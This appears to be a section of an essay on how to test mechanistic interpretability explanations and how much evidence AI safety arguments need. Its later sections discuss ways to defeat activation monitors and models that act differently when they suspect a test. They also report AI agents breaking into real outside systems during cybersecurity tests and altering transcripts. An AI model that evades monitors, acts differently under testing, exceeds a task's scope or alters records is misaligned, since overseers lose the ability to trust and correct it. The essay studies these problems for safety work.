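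Yin and Steinhardt tested learning from examples in a prompt, which is what many people now mean by in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues used the term more broadly, to mean that a model predicts later parts of a text better than earlier parts. They measured this by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th.

Copying helps much more under this second definition, because long texts repeat many names and phrases. Few-shot tasks like the list of opposites make up only a small part of ordinary text, so a model could become much worse at them with little effect on its average loss.

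The loss-based score can also indicate more in-context learning when an ablation makes the model worse. Suppose the loss falls from 3.0 at the 50th token to 2.6 at the 500th, an improvement of 0.4. If an ablation raises these losses to 3.6 and 2.9, the improvement grows to 0.7. Olsson and colleagues saw this effect when they ablated most heads other than induction heads. They suggested that the model can predict some tokens either with or without in-context learning, so damaging its ordinary prediction increases the contribution of in-context learning.

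The two findings are therefore compatible. The ablations are evidence against the claim that induction heads are the main cause of few-shot learning, at least in larger models, but they don't refute the claim that these heads cause much of the fall in loss over a long text. Testing that claim requires ablating the heads and measuring the loss.

Induction heads matter for some tasks. In one experiment from *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to learn patterns in artificial token sequences. Ablating all the induction heads reduced two smaller models to chance performance and severely impaired a third model, while ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. But a task built from recurring tokens favors heads that look for earlier matches, so this result may not extend to tasks such as giving a word's opposite.

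The two kinds of head are also hard to separate completely. Yin and Steinhardt found few heads that ranked near the top on both measures, but function vector heads still had fairly high induction scores, and induction heads had fairly high function vector scores. Many function vector heads behaved like induction heads earlier in training. They speculate that induction helps models learn the more complex function vector mechanism. Induction heads would then be important to few-shot learning even if the finished model relies on other heads.

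### Locating and editing facts

The third dispute is about where a language model stores a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called causal tracing to find out:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the representation of "Space Needle", so that it no longer gives the right answer.
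3. Restore one recorded activation at a time and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back.

Meng and colleagues found that restoring activations in the middle layers, at the last token of "Space Needle", had a large effect. They concluded that the MLPs there store the association between the Space Needle and Seattle.

They tested this by editing facts with ROME, a method that makes a small change to the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a new answer. A good edit also has to work when the question is rephrased and leave similar facts unchanged. Simply training GPT-J on the new facts made it give the new answer every time, but it also made the model wrong on nearly 90% of prompts about similar facts.

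ROME worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, and its results on rephrased questions were best around layer 18. Causal tracing had highlighted the same region, so Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they knew where the model stores facts.

#### Averages hide the mismatch

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that causal tracing barely predicts the best place to edit each fact. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little effect, and the choice of layer predicted an edit's success far better than the tracing result did.

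Tracing and editing results can peak at the same layer on average but at different layers for individual facts. Suppose the layer with the strongest tracing effect varies from 5 to 25 between facts, with 15 the most common, while edits to every fact work best at layer 15. Both averages will peak at layer 15, but someone who uses a particular fact's tracing result to choose which layer to edit will often choose a bad one.

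Hase and colleagues also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing results were related to success for one of these, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor. They point out that a successful edit at the place tracing identifies doesn't show that the edit had to be made there, that no other place was better, or that stronger tracing effects lead to better edits.

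#### What the result refutes

It helps to separate four claims:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Restoring certain activations brings back the right answer | Not refuted |
| Edits to the middle layers often work | Not refuted |
| The middle-layer MLPs store the fact | Not refuted, but successful edits are poor evidence for it |
| Tracing a fact shows the best place to edit it | Refuted for the models and editing methods tested |

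A defender of causal tracing can accept all of this and still reasonably argue that tracing identifies activations that carry information when the model answers, which is different from identifying where an edit will work. That information passes through many layers, and an edit may be able to override it at several of them. But anyone who makes this argument has to give up the original claim that successful edits confirm where the fact is stored.

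Later work raised doubts about the other claims too. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that many individual facts do not show the tracing pattern Meng and colleagues described. ROME edits were also much less reliable when the test reversed a relation or used a synonym. If an edited model says that the capital of Canada is Rome but does not complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada", the edit has changed the model's response to certain words more than its knowledge.

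Researchers still use causal tracing to decide where to edit. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) describes ROME and several later editing methods as relying on it, and uses it to choose a layer in a two-layer model. Choosing a layer this way may work well, since early or middle layers are often good places to edit, but a fixed rule might work just as well.

### Comparing the failures

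This table puts these cases alongside the main ones from earlier sections:

| Explanation | Test it passed | Counterexample | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks add numbers with the Clock algorithm | Formulas could replace most neurons with little effect | In similar networks, accuracy depends on the distance between the numbers | Many networks place numbers on circles |
| Networks combine shuffles by multiplying matrices | Removing the matrix product ruined performance | Neurons for related cosets behave differently despite using the same matrices | Each neuron uses one basic set of matrices |
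| Networks combine shuffles using cosets | Interventions had the predicted effects | The same interventions had similar effects where cosets are impossible | Neurons do sort shuffles by coset |
| Induction heads cause most in-context learning | They form as in-context learning improves | Few-shot learning depends more on other heads | They help to predict repeated text |
| Causal tracing shows where to edit a fact | Edits and tracing agreed on average | They barely agreed on individual facts | Restoring the traced activations brings back the answer |
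| The three-step IOI algorithm | The circuit kept 87% of the logit gap | The model usually succeeds when both names repeat | The same 26 heads matter on the new prompts |
| The simple account of induction heads | The claim about copying recovered 90% of the loss | All the claims together recovered 35% | The heads do match earlier tokens and copy |
| GPT-4's labels for neurons | High scores for predicting activations | Half the passages that activated the neurons did not fit | Some labels partly describe the strongest activations |
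| BERT's neuron 221 responds to questions about songs | The top Quora sentences fitted | The top sentences in other collections did not | The label may hold for Quora |
| Certain features represent reasoning | They were more active on reasoning text | A few inserted words activated many of them | They respond to wording common in such text |
| Probes detect whether statements are true | 81–83% accuracy on ordinary statements | 37–41% accuracy on negated ones | They detect something that often accompanies truth |

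New kinds of input exposed the most failures, namely the IOI algorithm and those in the last four rows. Rival explanations exposed three, for the Clock algorithm, matrix multiplication and in-context learning. A placebo control, a test of several claims at once, and a check of individual facts instead of averages exposed one each.

The table includes only explanations that failed, so it can't be used to estimate how often mechanistic explanations fail in general. The counts also don't show which test is best at finding errors. New inputs are easy to try, but few researchers have used causal scrubbing, so it has had little chance to expose errors.

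## How much testing a safety argument needs

How much testing an explanation needs depends on what people will do with it and what happens if it is wrong. Mistakes about induction heads or stored facts mostly waste researchers' time, but a mistake can do far more harm when the explanation is part of a safety argument, which is a structured case, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

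### Three uses of an explanation

An explanation needs the least testing when investigators use it only as a lead. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda imagines catching a model putting a security flaw into important monitoring code. The model may have wanted to disable the monitor, or it may have been confused. If a feature associated with concealment was active, investigators know where to look next. Most leads can be wrong without doing harm. If each takes an hour to check and one in ten is right, finding a correct one takes ten hours on average. At this stage, it is enough to check that the feature is active again on similar inputs and less active when the same model writes harmless code. But before anyone acts on the lead, they should test it with an intervention and compare it with a rival explanation.

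A safety argument that relies on a monitor needs the monitor's measured error rates. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are dangerous, and a monitor that reads activations catches 90% of these but flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises about 10,100 alarms, of which fewer than 1% are real. If the false alarm rate were 0.01%, it would raise about 190 alarms, and almost half would be real. So the tolerable rate of false alarms depends on how many alarms people can review. The tolerable rate of misses depends on how much harm the ten missed conversations could do and whether another safeguard would catch them.

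A safety argument can rely on a monitor without explaining exactly why it works, as long as someone has measured how often it misses dangerous conversations and how often it flags safe ones. Those measurements need to cover fresh conversations, new kinds of conversation and text written to evade the monitor. Even a weak monitor can help if its mistakes differ from those of the other safeguards, as Nanda has argued elsewhere. If two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous conversations, together they miss 1% when their misses are independent, but 10% when they miss the same ones.

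A mechanistic explanation needs the most testing when it is used to rule out a danger, for example to argue that a model has no mechanism for deceiving its overseers. If one failure could be catastrophic, keeping the chance of any failure in a million uses to about 1% requires a failure rate of 1 in 100 million. Testers would have to account for the whole network, search for counterexamples as hard as an attacker would, and show that their methods find dangerous mechanisms in models that have them.

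### Why absence is harder to show than presence

The claim that a mechanism is present concerns only one part of the network. A tester can support it by showing that intervening on that part changes the behavior as predicted and that a control intervention doesn't. The claim remains true even if the network contains many other mechanisms.

The claim that a network has no dangerous mechanism covers the whole network on every input it might receive. To support it, testers have to check every backup route and recognize a dangerous mechanism even in a form nobody has described. For example, the tests of the IOI circuit are strong evidence that GPT-2 small has name mover heads, but they leave open almost any mechanism in the heads and MLPs outside the circuit.

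Finding nothing is strong evidence that a mechanism is absent only if the search would probably have found it had it been there. Suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden dangerous mechanism. If their tools would find such a mechanism 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the chance to 1.1%. If the tools would find it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 8.2%.

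Investigators can estimate this detection rate by planting known mechanisms in test models and asking people who don't know where they are to find them. Even if the searchers find all ten of ten planted mechanisms, the true detection rate could be as low as 74% (with 95% confidence), because 0.74 to the power of 10 is about 5%. At that rate, finding nothing in the real model lowers a 10% chance of a hidden mechanism to 2.8%. A planted mechanism may also be easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training.

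### What a clean run of random tests can bound

Suppose a tester compares an explanation with the model on 3,000 random inputs and finds no counterexample. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent inputs include no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

For 3,000 inputs, the bound is 0.1%, so a million uses could still include 1,000 failures. (The same calculation with 59 draws gave the percentile bound for comparing circuits with their models.)

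| Random inputs without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 50,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

Reaching a bound of 1 in 100 million would take about 300 million inputs without a failure. The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero. If the tester finds one failure in 3,000 inputs, the bound rises to about 0.16%, and two failures raise it to 0.21%. A failure of the explanation may be harmless, since the model can depart from it without doing anything dangerous.

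Companies can run much larger tests. *The perilous state of frontier AI* reports that OpenAI simulated a model's deployment with about 1.3 million conversations, and that the lowest failure rate the method could measure was about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would occur about 5,000 times in a billion messages.

The bound also assumes that the tester recognizes every failure. If the tester notices only half of them, the bound for 3,000 inputs doubles to 0.2%. A search can also miss a whole group of cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports an example. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems, and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and that set contained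 a fourth incident. A bound calculated from the first search would not have applied to the missing set. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

### When the bound lapses

The bound applies only if the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the test inputs, which is not the case when an adversary chooses the inputs in use. Suppose an explanation fails on one input in a million. A random sample of 3,000 inputs has a 0.3% chance of including one of these failures, but an attacker who finds one can use it every time.

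Attackers can also target a monitor directly. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, cites experiments by Bailey and colleagues that lowered a probe's recall to zero, although the attackers needed access to the probe or control over the model's training. A tester should therefore try attacks with at least as much access as a real attacker could have. If these attacks fail, the tester still can't estimate the monitor's failure rate, because nobody knows what share of possible attacks the tester tried. The tester can only report which methods failed and how much effort went into them.

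#### A model that suspects a test

If a model behaves differently when tested, the test results also don't show how it will behave in normal use. Henry describes an example from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's report on its tests of that model. The model never misbehaved in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it to, but in more than 80% of them it said it suspected a test.

Anthropic's researchers then looked for directions in the activations that might represent this suspicion, and found some by comparing simple prompts such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". When they shifted the model's activations away from these directions, the model voiced less suspicion. It misbehaved in 0–5% of cases in most settings, and in up to 8–9% with some of the directions. Shifting the activations along random directions, as a control, had neither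 effect.

No failures in 100 runs would normally give an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, and the highest rates after the intervention were well above that. The control makes it unlikely that just any disturbance of the activations would have had the same effect, but it doesn't show that the chosen directions represent only the model's suspicion that it is being tested. A direction that separates fiction from reality might also affect how seriously the model takes the consequences of its actions. Anthropic thinks that recognizing a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Even at its worst, the altered model misbehaved no more often than its predecessor, which did so in about 11% of cases. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the original score of zero was unreliable, but weaker evidence about how often the model would misbehave in normal use.

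A tester can roughly correct for a model's suspicion that it is being tested by counting only the runs in which it doesn't mention one. If a model says it suspects a test in 80% of 3,000 runs and misbehaves in none of them, only 600 runs count, and the upper bound on its rate of misbehavior when it has no suspicion is 0.5% instead of 0.1%. This is still optimistic, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

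Failure rates can also differ greatly between settings for more ordinary reasons. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%) of a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organizations. The test deliberately allowed internet access, and some of the usual safeguards were off. The search of 481 million transcripts, most of which came from other kinds of work, had found only four incidents. Applying that low rate to cybersecurity tests with internet access would have greatly underestimated the risk.

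### Turning an explanation into a proof

A proof can provide guarantees about inputs that random tests miss. The simplest proof of a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible input, which is usually too slow. For example, if a network has to name the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. A compact proof uses an explanation of the network to reach a guarantee with less computation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method and tested it on small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list.

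As Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe it, the tester writes a verifier, a program that uses the network's weights and the explanation to calculate an accuracy that the network is certain to reach. Suppose the explanation is that an attention head attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. In outline, the verifier could then:

1. check, for each pair of numbers, how much more attention the larger one gets;
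2. check, for each number, that copying it raises the score of the right answer;
3. calculate the most that the remaining attention, which goes to smaller numbers, could raise a wrong answer;
4. count the lists on which the right answer must still win.

There are only 2,016 pairs of different numbers, so these checks can take much less work than running every list. If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee is still true but weak, because the verifier can't rule out errors from the parts left unexplained. Gross and colleagues found that a better explanation gives a higher guaranteed accuracy, so the guarantee can measure how faithful the explanation is.

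#### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation usually leaves a small error at each step, and if the error has no known pattern, the proof has to cover the worst case. Suppose the right answer leads by 0.9, and ten unexplained errors each raise or lower that lead by 0.1. If the errors were independent coin flips, all ten would lower the lead in only about one case in 1,000. But the proof has to allow for all ten lowering the lead on every input, so it can't guarantee that the model gets any input right.

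Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might replace worst-case guarantees with guarantees about typical cases. That would probably let the method handle larger networks, but such a guarantee is less useful against an adversary, who looks for the inputs on which the errors add up instead of cancelling.

#### What the group networks add

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used this method on the networks that combine shuffles of five cards. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for a little under half of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to run every input. The earlier explanations, based on matrices and cosets, had both passed several ablation tests, but they left out so much that neither gave a useful guarantee on its own.

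However, there are only 14,400 pairs of five-card shuffles, and anyone can run the network on all of them. Saving two thirds of that time has no practical value unless the method also works on networks too large to test on every input. The original experiments used one-layer transformers without MLPs, and Gross and colleagues couldn't shorten much of the part of the proof that deals with copying. They report that the proofs gave them no fundamentally new insights into the networks.

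A safety argument would face two further problems. A guarantee of 95% accuracy allows 50,000 errors in a million uses. A proof also needs an exact definition of success, which is easy to give for "name the largest number" but not for "don't deceive the user". A compact proof covers only the property that has been explicitly defined, as do the guarantees about how many features survive a paraphrase or which parts a circuit search selects.

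### Five kinds of evidence

Since proofs are out of reach for large models, most safety arguments have to combine weaker kinds of evidence. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, propose a standard protocol for doing this. Their survey, published in November 2026, divides the evaluation of an explanation into five dimensions. The last column applies them to the IOI explanation, using results already described:

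| Dimension | What it measures | What the IOI results suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether a part's estimated importance matches the effect of intervening on it | The name movers write the answer, but removing all three lowers the logit gap by only 5% |
| Completeness | How much of the behavior the identified parts account for | The circuit reproduces 15.2% of the model's errors under mean ablation |
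| Stability | Whether the result survives changes that shouldn't matter, such as a new random seed or a paraphrase | Faithfulness on one set of prompts is 0.956 with mean ablation and 0.644 with resampling |
| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behavior | The circuit alone keeps 87% of the logit gap |
| Human interpretability | Whether people predict or repair the model better with the explanation | The three-step algorithm gives the wrong prediction when both names repeat |

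Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers first define the behavior and the criteria for success, then choose baselines such as random directions and single neurons. Researchers should run the method with several random seeds and settings, measure all five dimensions, and report all results, including failures. For causal validity, they should compare the parts with random sets of parts of the same size.

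The survey defines necessity as 1 minus the fraction of its normal performance that the model keeps when the parts are removed. For the three name movers, this is only 1 − 0.95, or 0.05, because the backup heads compensate. Researchers who find a low necessity score therefore need to check for backups before concluding that a part does nothing.

It is also unclear how good a score has to be. The survey measures sensitivity to a method's settings as the highest result minus the lowest, divided by the average. If the type of ablation counts as a setting, the IOI circuit scores (0.956 − 0.644)/0.80, or 0.39. A score of zero would mean no sensitivity, but the formula doesn't determine whether 0.39 is acceptable. Barez and colleagues concede that thresholds may lack theoretical grounding and will need calibration against experience. They also warn that measuring all five dimensions takes substantial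 resources, especially when it involves studies with people.

The protocol would have exposed many of the failures described earlier, because it requires using random controls, testing paraphrases and examining the inputs that the explanation covers badly. But most of the scores are averages over test inputs, so a dangerous mechanism that is active on one input in 100,000 will barely affect those scores. The protocol is better suited to choosing a lead to investigate or building a monitor than to ruling out a danger.

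### Judging explanations by their usefulness

Some researchers think an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it helps with a real task. They include Buck Shlegeris, who co-developed causal scrubbing, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and other members of the team, describes their move away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and toward problems they can work on directly, with experiments to measure progress.

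Nanda argues that researchers easily fool themselves without an objective test. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and at first judged them by how well they reconstructed activations in an interpretable way, which Nanda says taught the team little. Testing them on practical tasks was more informative. They were good at suggesting explanations nobody had expected, but worse than simple probes at detecting a concept the researchers already had in mind. So sparse autoencoders look more useful for finding explanations to test than for building monitors.

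Nanda also points to the Sonnet experiment, where the successful method was to subtract the difference in activations between two kinds of prompt, which required no detailed understanding of the network. The team now tries to choose "proxy tasks" that it can study on current models and that resemble the problem it eventually wants to solve. When researchers explore something out of curiosity, they aim to check after about two weeks whether it helps with a proxy task.

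However, success on a proxy task may not carry over to the real one. Truth probes were useful for classifying ordinary statements but failed on negated ones, and results on the original task gave no reason to expect this. The pragmatic approach therefore requires testing on varied tasks, much as the mechanistic approach requires varied inputs.

#### The case for full understanding

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that judging interpretability by practical scores will lead people to keep whatever beats simpler methods and drop work that produces understanding but no immediate gain. It also argues that natural language autoencoders fail by both standards, since they can invent content and nobody can trace a description to a particular part of the activation. A reader's comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how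 their theories would change the world, so a field that funds only work with a foreseeable use may miss its most important discoveries.

One argument from safety is that only a nearly complete explanation of a network could support the claim that it contains nothing dangerous. Tools can still catch many problems without such an explanation, but they can't show that none remain.

Nanda doesn't dispute this, but doubts that anyone will achieve it. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports the view that the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda as saying that models are too complex for researchers to understand well enough to give robust guarantees.

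Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, is more optimistic. Henry reports its claim that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Goodfire also says its figures come from preliminary audits and that its graph of a trillion-parameter model covers only a hand-picked part. The two models it names have public weights, so other researchers with enough computing power can check the claim.

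If Goodfire is right, this would be a major advance toward full understanding, but understanding "most neurons" would still not be enough to rule out a danger. In a network with 10 million neurons, understanding 99% of them leaves 100,000 unexplained. Understanding neurons one at a time may not be enough either, as the early accounts of the group networks showed.

The pragmatic position is convincing for leads and monitors, where researchers can measure success directly. But it provides no way to show that a dangerous mechanism is absent, and supporters of full understanding do not yet have one that works on a large model. For now, a company that wants to rule out a catastrophe has to rely mostly on other evidence, such as what the model can do and how well the company can contain it.

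### What laboratories and evaluators do

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims to support its argument that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains how the claims fit together. Anthropic considers misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a wide range of inputs, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each kind, it argues that the misalignment is unlikely, that it would do little harm, or that the company would probably stop the harm in time.

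Much of this depends on the first claim, that the models are unlikely to be able to evade Anthropic's oversight without leaving evidence. Several later claims treat the lack of evidence for hidden misalignment as a reason to believe there is none. As in the earlier calculation about detection rates, finding nothing is strong evidence if the detection rate is 90% and very weak evidence if it is 20%. Anthropic has some evidence about that rate, because it deliberately trained models to be misaligned and found their behavior easy to detect. The limitations it lists include that models might be better at evading oversight than it believes, and that they might recognize tests more often.

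METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not sure its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. If limited capabilities are the main reason for confidence, the argument will weaken as models become more capable, even if every test result stays the same.

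The review was also limited in scope. Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight and based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review, but it redacted nothing and the conclusions did not change.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also become more pragmatic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months, partly because models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Anthropic already uses tools that turn activations into text in some of its monitors, but the team doesn't yet trust them as a primary line of defense, which is consistent with how often such descriptions contain invented details. The team also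 uses interpretability to investigate incidents, where a wrong lead does less damage.

Outside investigators often can't look inside a model. In July 2026, AI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henry notes that the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, had about 1,300 transcripts, mostly of the agents' written reasoning, and could not run the main model involved. METR found signs that agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An analysis of the model's activations might have provided separate evidence, but METR's published report doesn't mention one.

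In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the OpenAI incident, argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra thinks outside evaluators should spend less effort checking these claims and more producing their own evidence, and should publish enough of it for other scientists to reach their own conclusions. The same standard would suit mechanistic explanations.

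### A checklist

Some of the requirements for using an explanation in a safety argument come directly from published recommendations or practice:

1. Define the behavior and the criteria for success in advance, as Barez and colleagues and Lee and colleagues recommend.
2. Compare the proposed parts with random sets of the same size, as Barez and colleagues advise, and compare chosen directions with random ones, as Anthropic did with Sonnet.
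3. Report all five dimensions in the survey by Barez and colleagues, including the inputs that the explanation covers badly.
4. Check whether the model suspects a test, and whether its behavior changes when an intervention reduces that suspicion. Anthropic did this with Sonnet.
5. Publish enough evidence for outsiders to judge the conclusion themselves, as Cotra recommends.

The remaining requirements are inferences from the arithmetic and from the failures of earlier explanations:

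1. State whether the explanation is a lead, a monitor or grounds for ruling out a danger, and set the tolerable failure rate to match.
2. For a lead, repeat the observation on similar inputs and on a control before spending much time on it.
3. For a monitor, measure misses and false alarms on fresh inputs, new kinds of input and attempts at evasion, and compare it with a monitor that reads only the text.
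4. After *n* random inputs without a failure, report a possible failure rate of 3/*n*, and count only the inputs that resemble normal use.
5. Report the results of adversarial searches separately, with the attacker's access and effort, and don't convert them into a failure rate.
6. Before treating a failed search as evidence of absence, plant known mechanisms in test models and report how many the searchers found.
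7. To rule out a danger from the mechanism alone, account for the whole network or prove a bound on the harmful behavior. If neither is possible, state which other evidence the argument depends on, and repeat the assessment when the model's capabilities change.
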